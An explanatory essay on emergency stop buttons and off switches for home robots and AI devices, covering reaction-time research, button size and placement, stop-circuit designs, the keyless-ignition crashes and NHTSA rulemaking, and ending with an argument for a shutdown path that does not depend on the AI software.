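The position and size of an emergency stop button make a difference even when the device is already in someone's hand. Collins (1989) measured this for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*. A teach pendant is the hand-held control box that technicians use to program an industrial robot. Programming and maintenance are the riskiest times around such robots because people do this work within range of the arm, and people in a home are within range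 of their robot much of the time.

Collins tested stop buttons of two sizes in ten positions on a robot's pendant. The buttons were half an inch (1.3 cm) or one inch (2.5 cm) across, with the same stiffness, travel and height. Three positions were on the front of the pendant, three on the top edge and two on each side. Twelve men aged 21 to 30, none of whom had programmed or maintained industrial robots, stood behind a plywood barrier and watched a real robot repeat a task. Each man held down a touch pad on the pendant with three fingers. When the arm moved erratically, he let go of the pad and hit the stop button. After twenty practice stops, each man did 60 trials in random order, three for each combination of position and size.

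Averaging the positions on each surface gives these times for the movement from the pad to the button:

| Surface | Half-inch button | One-inch button |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.128 s | 0.115 s |
| Right side | 0.146 s | 0.140 s |
| Left side | 0.167 s | 0.153 s |
| Top edge | 0.166 s | 0.160 s |

Mean times for single positions ranged from 0.110 seconds, with a large button on the front, to 0.169 seconds, with a small one on the left side. The larger button was faster in all ten positions, by about 7% overall. Surface and diameter had statistically significant effects, but the exact position on a given surface did not. According to Collins, the front was faster because the hand could go straight to it but had to change direction to reach the top or sides. All twelve men held the pendant in the left hand and pressed with the right, which may explain why the right side was faster than the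 left.

Collins recommends putting the stop on the same surface as the other keys and making it larger than half an inch. This is sensible for a home robot too, but the measured times are a poor guide to an emergency at home. The hand started on the pendant, so nobody had to cross a room or search for the button. The timer started only when the fingers left the pad, so the times exclude noticing the fault and deciding to act. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) models that decision separately from the hand movement. The men were also young and safe behind a barrier, and Collins had told them to expect malfunctions.

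The best and worst button positions differed by 0.06 seconds, while walking 5 metres takes about fifty times as long. Moving the button from the robot's side to its front to save a few hundredths of a second matters less than making sure it isn't so small and grey that visitors overlook it.

### Easy to reach, easy to press by accident

In 1986 an American master's student tested several stop-button arrangements common on machinery and found that guards against accidental presses also hinder deliberate ones. People operated an unguarded button faster on average than a guarded one, and failed less often. A three-inch mushroom button did better than a seven-eighths-inch unguarded button. Redesigning the surface of the mushroom head also significantly reduced failed attempts under adverse conditions. Failed attempts matter more than average speed, because a larger button saved about a hundredth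 of a second in Collins's experiment, but someone who misses has to start the movement again and may not realise they missed.

Revision F of the military standard allows controls to be protected against accidental operation, as long as people can still operate them within the time required. Compliance publisher J. J. Keller reports that OSHA takes a similar position on rings and shrouds, and says a clear circle 120 millimetres across, centred on the button, is enough room. A humanoid's chest has space for that circle, but it would take up much of a small robot dog's back.

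The European Commission notes that collars on mobile and construction machinery can also keep debris from building up around the button and jamming it. Crumbs and modelling clay could jam a toy's button in the same way.

Revision F lists several ways to prevent accidental operation, but most work badly on a walking robot in a home with a toddler. A cover or an interlock requires an extra movement, which conflicts with ISO's rule that a single action must be enough. People with weak hands could not use a control that has to be turned. Making the button stiffer won't help much, because a toddler who leans on it can easily exceed the ADA's 22-newton limit. A toddler's finger can also reach a button that is recessed to protect it from an adult's elbow.

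The remaining option is to change the button's height. A button between 91 and 122 centimetres from the floor is above the advisory range for three- and four-year-olds but still within a wheelchair user's reach. Children can stretch and climb, so this would reduce accidental presses but not eliminate them. The added height would also make it harder for a four-year-old to stop the robot if it were hurting a younger sibling.

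The best height for the button depends on what happens in a false stop. If the robot sits down gently, a lower button is clearly better, because a toddler's press only interrupts a chore, while a button out of reach could lead to an injury. If the robot might topple, a lower button is dangerous, because the toddler who pressed it is standing right beside the robot. It is better to make the stop safe first, as ISO requires anyway, and then lower the button. Frequent false stops are also a risk, since an exasperated parent may tape a cup over the button.

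### Cases that test the idea

A wheelchair user needs room to approach a button as well as a button at a reachable height. The ADA rules require clear floor space of at least 30 by 48 inches (76 by 122 cm) in front of or beside a control, and they lower the highest permitted reach to 44 or 46 inches when the person must lean far over an obstruction. A robot washing dishes has its front against the sink. If its only button is on its chest, a wheelchair user can't get to it, and a standing adult would have to reach around the moving arms. A second button on its back would solve both problems.

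A child with a talking toy can reach the switch all day but may not know that there is anything to stop. The adult who would recognise the danger is often in another room, and has to hear the conversation, get to the toy and take it from a child who may not want to give it up. A hold-to-run button, which stops the toy when released, avoids much of this because the child doesn't have to recognise a danger to let go.

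Someone whose arm is caught under a robot may be able to move only one hand, and only a few centimetres, so a button half a metre away is out of reach. Revision F permits a foot-operated shutdown control where people can't free their hands to reach a switch. It also requires a "dead man" control, which shuts the system down when the operator stops applying force or input, wherever an incapacitated operator could create a critical condition. A pedal suits a fixed machine but would be difficult to provide for a robot that walks around the house. A dead man control works only while someone is operating the robot by hand, and a home robot mostly works unattended.

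Pressure-sensitive skin that stops the robot when it squeezes something would help a trapped person more, because they would not have to reach anything. But because the skin is an automatic safeguard, it could not replace the emergency stop. The European Commission takes the view that mats, light curtains and laser scanners cannot replace it either.

Stopping a robot may not free a person's arm from its grip. BG ETEM's *Safety in Construction and Design of Printing and Paper Converting Machines*, a guide from a German accident insurer, treats the release of trapped people as a separate subject from emergency stop devices. A robot that stops while gripping at full force still needs a way for someone to open its hand.

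A bystander can usually get to the device but may not know how to stop it. A pedestrian beside a delivery robot that has pinned a dog's lead has no app, manual or account, and may wonder whether they are allowed to touch somebody else's machine. A large red button on a yellow background shows where the control is and implies that anyone may use it. It also attracts pranks, and a company whose robots are stopped by teenagers ten times a day will want to hide the button, so a standard would have to forbid hiding it.

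Distance rules work only if the control stays where it is, so they fail for a robot that walks away. A person following the robot can reach the button only by moving faster than it does, and the time needed is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. At Dentec's pace of 1.7 metres per second, a person 5 metres behind a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs about 7 seconds to catch it, and the robot covers about 7 metres in that time.

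Catching up with the robot may also be dangerous, because if it is swinging its arms, it may injure the person who reaches for its button. Wall buttons that signal the robot by radio would let people stop it from a distance. Leuze advises that, where appropriate, an emergency stop should cover the whole area visible from the button, so a button by the kitchen door could stop any robot in sight. The robot would still need a button on its own body, because a person it has cornered is unlikely to be near the wall button.

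## How quickly is quickly enough

A stop control is quick enough if people can use it before the device hurts someone. A button that takes three seconds to reach is good enough if the robot needs five seconds to injure anyone, but too slow if it needs only one.

The available time runs from the first sign of danger to the moment harm occurs. Within it, a person has to notice the danger, decide to act, reach the control and operate it, which together make up the response time. The device then needs some time to stop being dangerous, which is the stopping time. The control is quick enough if

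response time + stopping time < available time

### Where the time goes

In the 1980s, researchers wanted to know how slowly an industrial robot's arm had to move for the technician programming it to stop it in time. Helander, Karwan and Etherton set out the calculation in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*. They split the response time, T, into three parts:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

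Tp is the time a person takes to perceive the movement and recognise it as possibly dangerous. Td is the time to decide whether to press the button, and Tm is the time to move the hand to it.

If the robot is a distance d away and approaches at speed v, it reaches the person after d/v seconds. At 0.4 metres per second, a robot 0.6 metres away leaves the person 1.5 seconds. The 1987 paper mistakenly gives this time as v/d. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a longer report on the same model, makes the same mistake at first but later uses d/v.

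People can fail by responding too late, or by seeing the movement in time but mistaking it for a harmless one. The model adds the probabilities of these two failures to get the overall risk. A faster button helps only the people who would have responded too late.

The model leaves out what the robot does after the press. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, included the delay in the robot's controller and the time it takes to brake. If Ts stands for those two together, the test for an approaching robot becomes

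Tp + Td + Tm + Ts < d/v

Perception usually takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but it depends heavily on how noticeable the movement is. Helander and Karwan propose this formula:

Tp = Ip + Kp e^−(λ−δ)

Here λ measures how easy the movement is to perceive. It is a weighted sum of the robot's speed, its size, its contrast with the background and the demands of whatever else the person is doing, with the weights left for later experiments to determine. The threshold δ is the lowest value of λ at which anyone could reasonably notice the movement. Below δ, for example when the person's back is turned, the formula doesn't apply because the person never notices the movement. Ip is the shortest possible perception time, perhaps 50 milliseconds, and Kp is the extra time a person needs when the movement is only just noticeable, perhaps 250 milliseconds.

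For the hand movement they use a version of Fitts' law, a rule from experimental psychology about how long people take to hit a target:

Tm = I log₂(D/S + 0.5)

The time to move a hand to a button is I × log₂(D/S + 0.5), where D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. If the hand is 40 centimetres from a button 4 centimetres across, and I is 100 milliseconds, then D/S is 10, log₂(10.5) is about 3.39, and the movement takes about 0.34 seconds.

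Because of the logarithm, halving the size of that button adds only about a tenth of a second, and so does doubling the distance. The effect of size may be even smaller, since Collins found that doubling a button's diameter saved only about a hundredth of a second. The law covers only buttons within arm's reach, so it leaves out any time spent walking to the button.

### Why people hesitate

A home robot makes thousands of harmless movements, and a dangerous one can look much the same at first. Helander, Karwan and Etherton model the decision to press the stop button with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a meaningful signal from similar-looking noise. Pressing the button in response to a real danger is a hit, letting a dangerous movement continue is a miss, and stopping a safe movement is a false alarm.

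The theory gives the amount of evidence a person should wait for before pressing:

β = g × (1 − p)/p

p is the proportion of movements that are dangerous, and g is how much worse it is to stop a safe movement than to leave it alone, divided by how much worse it is to miss a dangerous movement than to stop it. The person should press as soon as what they see is more than β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one.

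Suppose one movement in a thousand is dangerous, and a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm. Then β, the threshold for pressing, is about 1, and the person should press as soon as the movement looks more like a dangerous one than a safe one. If stopping makes the robot drop a pan of soup, and a false alarm therefore does ten times as much harm as before, β rises to 10. A sensible person then waits for much clearer evidence while the robot keeps approaching. In a factory, pressure to keep the production line moving may also discourage people from stopping the robot, and Helander and Karwan expect this pressure to cause misses.

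Helander and Karwan cite studies in which observers set their threshold, β, closer to 1 than the theory recommends. When danger is common or an injury would be very serious, the recommended β is below 1, so people who set it closer to 1 wait longer than they should.

A false alarm can also be embarrassing. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which a dancer moved beside a robot arm while another person kept a hand over a red stop button. When the arm came close to the dancer's thigh, the operator pressed the button, the robot froze with a loud clunk, and the operator said "sorry". An audience member said it had been "very close". The operator apologised for a justified press even though pressing the button was their whole job, so a guest in somebody else's kitchen will probably hesitate to press one.

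Designers can shorten people's hesitation before pressing stop by making an unnecessary stop easy to recover from. A cooking robot that puts the pan down gently, keeps its place in the recipe and needs only a simple reset gives people less reason to wait. Better lighting and training also help, by making dangerous movements easier to tell from safe ones.

### What the experiments found

Helander, Karwan and Etherton ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. Each man watched a robot arm move to a target and back 20 to 30 times per trial, and struck a palm button each of the three times it went past the target. The men reacted faster when the arm moved faster, presumably because the fault was easier to see. Their reaction time was about 400 milliseconds at 15 centimetres per second, 310 at 25 and 250 at 45. But the arm still overran the target further at the highest speed, by an average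 of 10.9 centimetres compared with 6 at the lowest.

Sugimoto and colleagues had measured longer times in Japan in 1984. Eleven people pressed a teach-pendant button that should have raised the robot's arm, but the arm came towards them instead, as though they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, and the time two standard deviations above that average was 1.42 seconds.

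At 14 centimetres per second, an arm travels about 7 centimetres in the average time and 20 centimetres in the longer time of 1.42 seconds. A technician's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot, so the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association recommended 14 centimetres per second as the top speed for this work. American and international standards allowed 25 centimetres per second, at which the arm would travel 36 centimetres in the longer time. Helander and Karwan call that limit "clearly arbitrary".

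According to the 1987 conference paper on Sugimoto's experiment, participants pushed a stop button, but according to the longer report, they released a button they were already holding. If the longer report is right, the 0.53 seconds include no time for reaching, and someone who had to find a separate stop button would need longer.

In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. A medium-sized industrial robot started moving after a random wait, and participants pressed a stop button they were already holding. Some watched the robot, and others rested a hand on it and felt it move. In some trials they also read numbers aloud from a screen, or added one to each digit before saying it. The table gives average response times in milliseconds, with standard deviations.

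| How they noticed, and what else they were doing | Aged 64 to 75 | Aged 22 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, no other task | 207 ± 72 | 197 ± 75 |
| Touch, reading numbers | 296 ± 81 | 225 ± 77 |
| Touch, adding | 440 ± 141 | 292 ± 91 |
| Sight, no other task | 263 ± 80 | 237 ± 84 |
| Sight, reading numbers | 377 ± 92 | 310 ± 66 |

When people had nothing else to do, age made no significant difference to their speed. A second task slowed both groups, but it slowed the older group more. Three of the nine older people were about as fast as the young participants, and the other six were clearly slower.

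Touch worked better than sight because the robot pushed the person's hand, interrupting what they were doing. Sound worked worst. In a preliminary trial with a smaller robot, people who had to listen for its motor missed the movement 30% of the time from 50 centimetres away and half the time from 150.

In the same preliminary trial, people with a hand already on the button took 390 milliseconds, and people whose hand was away from it took 718. The extra third of a second is about what Fitts' law gives for the 40-centimetre reach worked out above.

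Poor visibility adds more delay. *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot* (Beauchamp, 1989) measured how far a robot moved before five students and four industrial workers responded. It moved further when the light was very dim (10 lux), when the person had a more demanding task, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Raising the light above 100 lux made no difference. A robot that works at night therefore needs either a lit room or a lower speed.

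More recent studies of ageing report similar reaction times. In *Influence of age and cognitive demand on motor decision making under uncertainty*, older adults took 371 milliseconds on average to react in a simple condition and 420 in a complex one, compared with 335 and 364 for young adults. The gap was larger in *Effects of Aging on Postural Responses to Visual Perturbations During Fast Pointing*, where a fast reach took older adults 526 milliseconds and young adults 383.

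Mistakes may matter more than these differences. *Age-related differences in correction behavior for unintended acceleration* found that older adults were about as fast as younger ones to press a pedal when a red signal appeared, but slower to take their foot off when the pedal turned out to be the wrong one. An older person who hits the wrong button on a crowded panel may lose more time than their reaction speed would suggest, which is another reason to have one large stop button that looks like nothing else on the device.

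### A worked example

Suppose an older person is reading at the kitchen table when a robot 0.6 metres away starts moving towards them. The stop button is 4 centimetres across and 40 centimetres from the person's hand. After the person presses it, the robot slows at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds.

The calculation takes the time for noticing and deciding from Fukaya's older group, who watched the robot while reading. They averaged 377 milliseconds, and three standard deviations above that is about 0.65 seconds. Adding 0.34 seconds for the reach gives a response time of 0.99 seconds. This total errs slightly on the safe side because it counts the final press twice, as the 0.65 seconds already includes pressing a button held in the hand.

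During the response time the robot moves at full speed. While it brakes, its average speed is half of that, so the total distance it travels is

v × (T + Ts/2)

| Situation | Response time + stopping time | Available time | Distance travelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s, button within reach | 1.29 s | 1.5 s | 0.46 m | Stops 14 cm short |
| 0.8 m/s, button within reach | 1.29 s | 0.75 s | 0.91 m | Hits the person |
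| 0.4 m/s, button 3 m away | 4.29 s | 1.5 s | 1.66 m | Hits the person |

In the last row the person walks to the button at 1 metre per second, which adds 3 seconds. The distances in the two failing rows are how far the robot would go if nobody were in the way.

By the same formula, the highest speed that passes is 0.53 metres per second, a slow walk, when the button is within reach, and 0.14 metres per second when it is 3 metres away. At the lower speed, the robot would take more than half a minute to cross a five-metre kitchen.

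The example assumes a favourable stopping time. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how long a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, took to come to a balanced standstill, and found that it took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. A robot in the middle of a step has to finish placing its foot before it can stand still. With a stopping time of 1.0 seconds, the robot in the first row would travel 0.596 metres and stop 4 millimetres from the person. Even that assumes steady braking from the moment of the press, which a robot in mid-step may not manage. The simpler comparison of times doesn't account for the robot slowing down, so this robot would fail it, which seems the better result.

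A wireless button adds its own delay. *Athena* (2026) reports switching a rescue robot's remote stop a thousand times in each of five situations, including through the wall of a building. The longest delay was about the same as a person's reaction time. The robot also cuts its own power if it receives no message for 300 milliseconds. At 0.4 metres per second, a robot covers 12 centimetres in that time, nearly all of the 14-centimetre margin in the first row.

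The distance of 0.6 metres is realistic. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a 1.18-metre humanoid walked at 0.4 metres per second towards 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse button to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. With its arms down, the robot came to rest 62 to 66 centimetres away on average, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. The experiment measured comfort rather than reaction time, because people saw the robot coming and had the mouse ready.

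When the robot held its arms straight out in front, people stopped it about 98 centimetres away. They were right to want more room. If the 0.6 metres in the example were measured from the robot's chest and its hands reached 45 centimetres further forward, only 15 centimetres would be left, which the robot would cover in less than 0.4 seconds at the lower speed. The distance in the test has to be measured from the nearest part of the robot that could hurt someone.

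### Why averages and standard walking speeds mislead

A designer who used the average response of Fukaya's older group instead of the slow response would let the robot move at 0.69 metres per second rather than 0.53. At the higher speed, the robot would hit roughly half of the group.

The 0.65 seconds, which is three standard deviations above the mean, is better read as a plausible slow response than as a limit that almost nobody exceeds. If response times followed a normal distribution, only about one in 700 would be slower. But they usually have a long tail of very slow responses, and nine people are too few to show how long that tail is.

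The ready-made speeds in machinery standards are also the wrong ones to borrow. ISO 13855 deals with how far safeguards such as light curtains have to be from a hazard. (A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one.) Ding and colleagues give its formula as

S = K × T + C

In this formula, S is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard, and T is the total time the system takes to stop. C allows for how far a person can reach through before the curtain detects them. K is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 metres per second for someone walking and 2 metres per second for a hand.

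Those speeds are high because the formula is about people moving towards danger, who get hurt sooner if they walk faster. For someone going to a stop button, it is safer to assume a slow walk. A 3-metre walk takes 1.9 seconds at 1.6 metres per second, but 6 seconds at the 0.5 metres per second of a person with a walking frame. A designer who took K from ISO 13855 would therefore allow that person less than a third of the time they need.

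The figure of 1.6 metres per second may not be cautious enough even for a hand moving towards danger. American rules use it as a hand speed to decide how far from a power press to put the buttons that start it, so that an operator can't press them and then get a hand under the press before it closes. According to Schall and Huangfu, the figure comes from research published in 1935 that measured five men. Their test of 60 students suggests that it may not protect some operators when the buttons are high up.

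Jensen and Stobbe (2016), in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, found that hand speed changed with the position of the buttons, and that many reaches were faster than 1.6 metres per second. They object to designing for any average, since about half of operators are faster. Jensen also re-examined measurements of 60 working press operators from a study whose investigators had concluded that the 1.6 figure was inadequate for many of the faster operators. A stop button designed for average hand speed has the opposite problem, because about half of operators would take longer than expected to reach it.

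### Surprise takes longer than the laboratory suggests

Participants in these experiments knew that the robot would misbehave and which button to press. In the American pilot, between one in ten and one in seven movements went wrong. By contrast, a family might live with a robot for two years before it does anything dangerous.

In Fukaya's preliminary trial, people responded clearly more slowly once they had to wait more than two minutes, even when watching the robot was their only job. People who read during a wait of two to three minutes, with a hand away from the button, took 922 milliseconds on average to respond, and people playing a computer game took 913. Fukaya notes that people are bad at waiting for a fault that may never come, and that some inspection work includes deliberate defects to keep the inspectors alert. Nobody will plant faults in a home device to keep its owner alert.

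Some people never respond to a robot's unexpected movement. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that the real problem may be whether a busy technician notices the movement. The paper attributes 145 of the 170 cases it reviews to robots that started suddenly, that nobody had stopped, or that moved out of control. A still robot may have finished its job or may be pausing before its next movement, and Helander and Karwan point out that even experienced operators struggle to tell why a robot has stopped and whether it is safe to approach.

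None of these experiments measured a frightened person at home, so nobody knows how much time to add for surprise. In the worked example, the robot that passes stops 14 centimetres short, a distance it covers in 0.36 seconds at its original speed. A person who hesitates for that long gets hit. A careful designer would treat the laboratory figures as the least time people need and require a much larger margin.

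### When no button can be fast enough

If the design fails the test, a better button is rarely enough, and the designer has to change the machine. Even a button already under the person's hand saves only the 0.34 seconds needed to reach it, and the robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would still travel 0.64 metres.

Slowing a robot gives people more time to react, but only if they keep their distance. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi in which students stood as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. Their median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second, but 1.3 centimetres when it moved at 14. At those distances, the fast arm would have reached them in about 0.4 seconds and the slow arm in less than a tenth of a second. Helander and Karwan warn that a laboratory may encourage students to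 take such risks, but people at home may well trust a slow robot too. A slow robot can also trap someone against a wall, so it needs a limit on force as well as speed.

More distance helps at any speed, and the robot can do much to maintain it. It can stay a set distance from people unless someone calls it over, walk with its arms folded, and slow down as it gets nearer. The designer can then use the same test to work out how much distance each speed requires.

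Automatic stopping removes the slowest step, which is waiting for a person to react. The light curtain that Ding and colleagues used detects an intrusion in 11 milliseconds, and the stop command reaches the robot about a tenth of a second later when the wireless link is working normally. With that delay instead of a human one, the robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel about 0.22 metres instead of 0.91. A home can't have a light curtain round every table, so the sensors would have to be on the robot, where they could miss things a fixed curtain would catch. The robot would still need an emergency stop for the dangers its sensors missed.

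Fukaya also favours automatic protection. It is better to make the machine safe for people who respond slowly than to test older workers and choose only the fast ones, because even fast people lose concentration. This matters even more at home, where users are not selected for their reaction times.

A person using a hold-to-run control stops the robot by letting go, so they don't have to find or reach anything. If the older reader in the example held such a control and took 0.65 seconds to let go, the robot could move at up to 0.75 metres per second and still stop in time. A frightened person may grip harder instead of letting go, which is why many industrial pendants have a three-position switch that stops the robot if the operator either releases it or squeezes it hard.

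The best-known household example is the walk-behind power mower. US safety rules require its blade to stop within 3 seconds after the operator lets go of the control on the handle. The rule works because the operator is at the handle when the blade starts to slow down, and has to walk round or reach down to get to it. Three seconds would be far too long if the operator's foot were already under the mower. The available time is the time a person needs to reach the blade, so the limit should be set for a fast walker.

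The mower's control protects a child standing beside the blade only if the operator sees the child and lets go. A home robot mostly works unattended, so hold-to-run suits only the few jobs in which a person is already working with the robot and the danger is greatest, such as helping someone out of a chair or moving the arms by hand to clean them.

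## What a physical off switch does, and why it should not depend on the AI

A person can reach a stop button in time and still fail to stop the device, because what the button does depends on the circuit behind it.

### Four circuits behind a button

In a talking toy with a hard switch, all current from the battery flows through the switch. Sliding it to "off" separates two pieces of metal and breaks the circuit. Charge stored on the circuit board may run the electronics for a fraction of a second longer, and then the processor, microphone and loudspeaker all stop. The switch doesn't rely on software, so it works whether the toy's program is working, frozen or halfway through a sentence.

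Too much current, such as from a short circuit, can weld a switch's metal contacts together, so the switch may still move but the device stays on. The direct opening action that ISO 13850 requires prevents this. A hard switch also fails if current can bypass it. A robot might run from its charging dock while its battery switch is off, or a small backup battery might keep one circuit board powered. The designer has to put the switch where all power passes through it.

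A soft power button carries almost no current. Pressing it changes the voltage on one pin of a processor. Software detects the change, waits a few hundredths of a second to rule out electrical noise, and notifies the operating system. The operating system signals each program to save its work and close, then sends a command that cuts the power. This protects files from damage and could let a robot sit down before the power goes off.

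Nearly every step in that sequence is software, so the button fails if the software freezes, if an overloaded processor is slow to handle the press, or if the system waits for a program that never closes. An update can also change what the button does. A broken wire can disable the button too. Most soft buttons complete a circuit when pressed, so if the wire breaks, the processor receives the same signal as when nobody is pressing the button, and the family discovers the fault only when they need the button.

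Most laptops and phones therefore have a second path from the same button, through a separate power controller. A short press still goes to the software. If the button stays down for several seconds (about four on a typical PC), a timer in the controller runs out and the controller cuts the power, whatever the software is doing. This is why holding the button down turns off a frozen laptop.

The long hold is a serious drawback on anything that moves. A robot walking at 0.4 metres per second covers 1.6 metres during a four-second hold, and its owner would have to keep pressing the button the whole time. On some devices a long hold causes a restart, so the assistant is running again within a minute. On others the main software can change the hold time or disable the override, so the second path is no longer independent of the software. Both paths also use the same button, so neither works if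 it breaks.

Many factory machines use a two-channel safety relay. The emergency stop button has two pairs of contacts, both closed while the machine runs. Each pair supplies current to its own relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The two relays are wired one after the other in the motors' power supply, so either can cut the power alone. Pressing the button cuts the current to both electromagnets, and springs then open the relays.

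A broken wire in this circuit stops the machine, just as pressing the button does, instead of disabling the button. If one relay welds shut, the other still cuts the power. The welded relay also holds a monitoring contact out of position, which prevents the machine from restarting until someone repairs the relay.

Only two separate faults, or one that affects both channels, can defeat the relay. A power surge could weld both relays at once. The channels also share the red button, and if the contacts come loose from the back of it, pressing it does nothing. Some manufacturers sell contact blocks that stop the machine if they fall off. The monitoring typically checks the relays only when they switch, so if nobody has used a home robot's stop for two years, one channel could have been broken for most of that time. Pressing the button once a month would usually reveal the first fault before a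 second one occurred.

The table shows what each design does in four situations.

| Situation | Hard switch | Soft button | Soft button with long-press override | Two-channel relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main software has frozen | Stops | Keeps running | Stops after the hold | Stops |
| A wire to the button breaks | Loses power at once | Press does nothing | Press does nothing | Stops at once |
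| One pair of button contacts sticks | May keep running | Press may do nothing | Press may do nothing | Stops, then won't restart |
| A visitor operates it once, briefly | Stops | Stops if the software responds | Stops if the software responds | Stops |

"Stops" in the last column usually means only the motors, unless the designer also routes the microphone's supply through the relay.

### Microphone mutes

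Microphone buttons differ in the same way. Some cut the microphone's power or its signal wire, so no sound reaches the processor. In the best designs, the warning light runs off the same circuit and can come on only when the microphone is disconnected. Other buttons signal the software to ignore or discard the sound, but the microphone keeps working. The software also controls the light, so a bug, a bad update or an intruder could leave the light on while the microphone is still working.

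The mute button can flip a small electronic latch that cuts the microphone's power, instead of breaking the circuit with its own contacts, as long as the main processor can read the latch but not change it. If an owner can turn the microphone back on from an app, software controls the mute. A sliding cover over a camera lens is easier to trust, because anyone can see whether it is closed.

A mute switch that cuts the circuit can still leave a microphone connected, such as one built into the camera. Families may also not expect that muting a device for privacy removes one of its deactivation controls, because a device with its microphone disconnected can't pick up a shouted "stop".

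### The car button that needed a three-second hold

A stop button can work as designed and still fail because the person pressing it doesn't know how to use it. On 28 August 2009, a borrowed Lexus ES 350 crashed at very high speed at the end of a highway near San Diego, killing the driver, Mark Saylor, and three members of his family. Saylor had served in the California Highway Patrol for 19 years. An investigator found that the wrong floor mat had apparently trapped the accelerator pedal.

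The car had a start/stop button instead of a key. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposal from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that the button stopped the engine immediately when the car was stationary. When the car was moving, the driver had to hold the button for up to three seconds, and nothing on the dashboard indicated this. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 100 metres in three seconds.

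The Saylor crash is weak evidence about the button, because nobody who could have said whether Saylor pressed it survived. A crash in July 2007 is better evidence, because the driver lived. A Toyota Camry accelerated out of control and hit another car, killing the other driver. The Camry's driver reported pressing the power button several times, unaware that it had to be held for three seconds.

Toyota's rule had the sensible purpose of preventing someone from turning off a moving car by accident. NASA engineers who examined the problem for NHTSA explained that it failed in an emergency because frightened people fall back on the action they have practised, which for these drivers was a brief push. A brief push did not turn off a moving car, however many times the driver repeated it.

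NHTSA also had complaints from drivers who had tried the button in a runaway car without success. The agency acknowledged that these were self-reported, that nobody had investigated most of them, and that they could not show how common the problem was. It acted early because keyless ignition was spreading fast. Annual production of cars with it had grown from about 5,000 in model year 2002 to more than 1.2 million in 2008.

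The 2011 proposal would have required a half-second press to stop the engine within about a second, whether the car was moving or parked. NHTSA judged half a second long enough to prevent most accidental stops and short enough for drivers to accept every day. Most manufacturers would have needed to change only their software. The agency took the half-second figure from SAE International's *Keyless Ignition Control Design* (2011), a voluntary industry guideline that allowed a press of half a second to two seconds. NHTSA objected to that range because drivers would still have had to learn how long to press in each car.

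NHTSA also considered a separate kill switch, preferably red and in plain view. Ideally, drivers would use it every time they turned off the engine, so that they would know it in an emergency. US rules require a supplemental engine stop on the right handlebar of every motorcycle. The agency didn't propose one for cars because of the cost, and because it couldn't tell whether drivers would find it easier to use than a standardised button.

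The proposal then stalled. In 2021 Congress ordered a rule on a different danger of keyless cars, carbon monoxide getting into the house when people leave the engine running in a garage. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2023), a vehicle safety consultancy, Ford and GM had begun fitting automatic shutoffs against this in 2012. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) lists the new rule under the same file number as the 2011 proposal, with a revised version due in summer 2025. In a letter published that November by Senator Markey's office (2025), ten senators complained that the revised version still hadn't appeared. In August 2026 the stated scope of eCFR's *Standard No. 114; Theft protection and rollaway prevention*, the federal standard that the proposal would have amended, was still theft and rollaway.

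Manufacturers have meanwhile made the button easier to use in an emergency. Toyota's *Emergency, in case of*, a page from an owner's manual, tells drivers to hold the switch for at least two seconds or press it briefly three times or more. Kia's *How to stop the engine in case of an emergency* gives much the same instructions, including for electric cars. Honda's *Emergency Engine Stop* requires a two-second hold or three firm presses, though the manual for a 2016 Honda Jazz requires only two presses. The rule varies between cars, but someone jabbing at the button in a panic will probably meet all of these requirements without knowing them.

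NHTSA thought repeated presses would be unnecessary once every car responded to the same half-second push. Accepting both would be safer, because a frightened driver may tap the button too briefly even if every car works the same way. A home robot should stop at the first press, however brief. Toyota's designers wanted a delay because accidentally switching off an engine at speed is dangerous, but a robot that stops gently doesn't have that problem.

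The garage cases show another weakness of a button that springs back after each press. It looks the same whether the engine is on or off, whereas the angle of an ignition key shows which. One Lexus owner who complained to NHTSA went to bed with the car running in the garage and woke at 2:15 a.m. to a carbon monoxide alarm. The engine had been too quiet to notice, and a listening toy is just as easy to miss. A rocker or slide switch shows its position, though with a soft switch that position shows only what the user asked for.

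Walford (2026), in *NHTSA*, reports that the agency plans to require a "robust and obvious" way out of new cars, after concern about Tesla's electronic door handles. A stop control should also be robust and obvious, because it is useless if it fails with the electronics or if only the owner knows how it works. A stop control would matter more in a car without a brake pedal, where the passenger has no other familiar way to stop. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a US proposal from June 2026 to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automated driving.

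### The argument for an independent shutdown path

An independent shutdown path lets the control put the device in a safe state even if the AI and its software fail.

1. A stop has to work when the thing it stops has failed.
2. A control that the same software reads can fail along with that software.
3. Nobody can yet show that learned software is as reliable as a safety function has to be.
4. The stop therefore needs a path that is separate from the AI.

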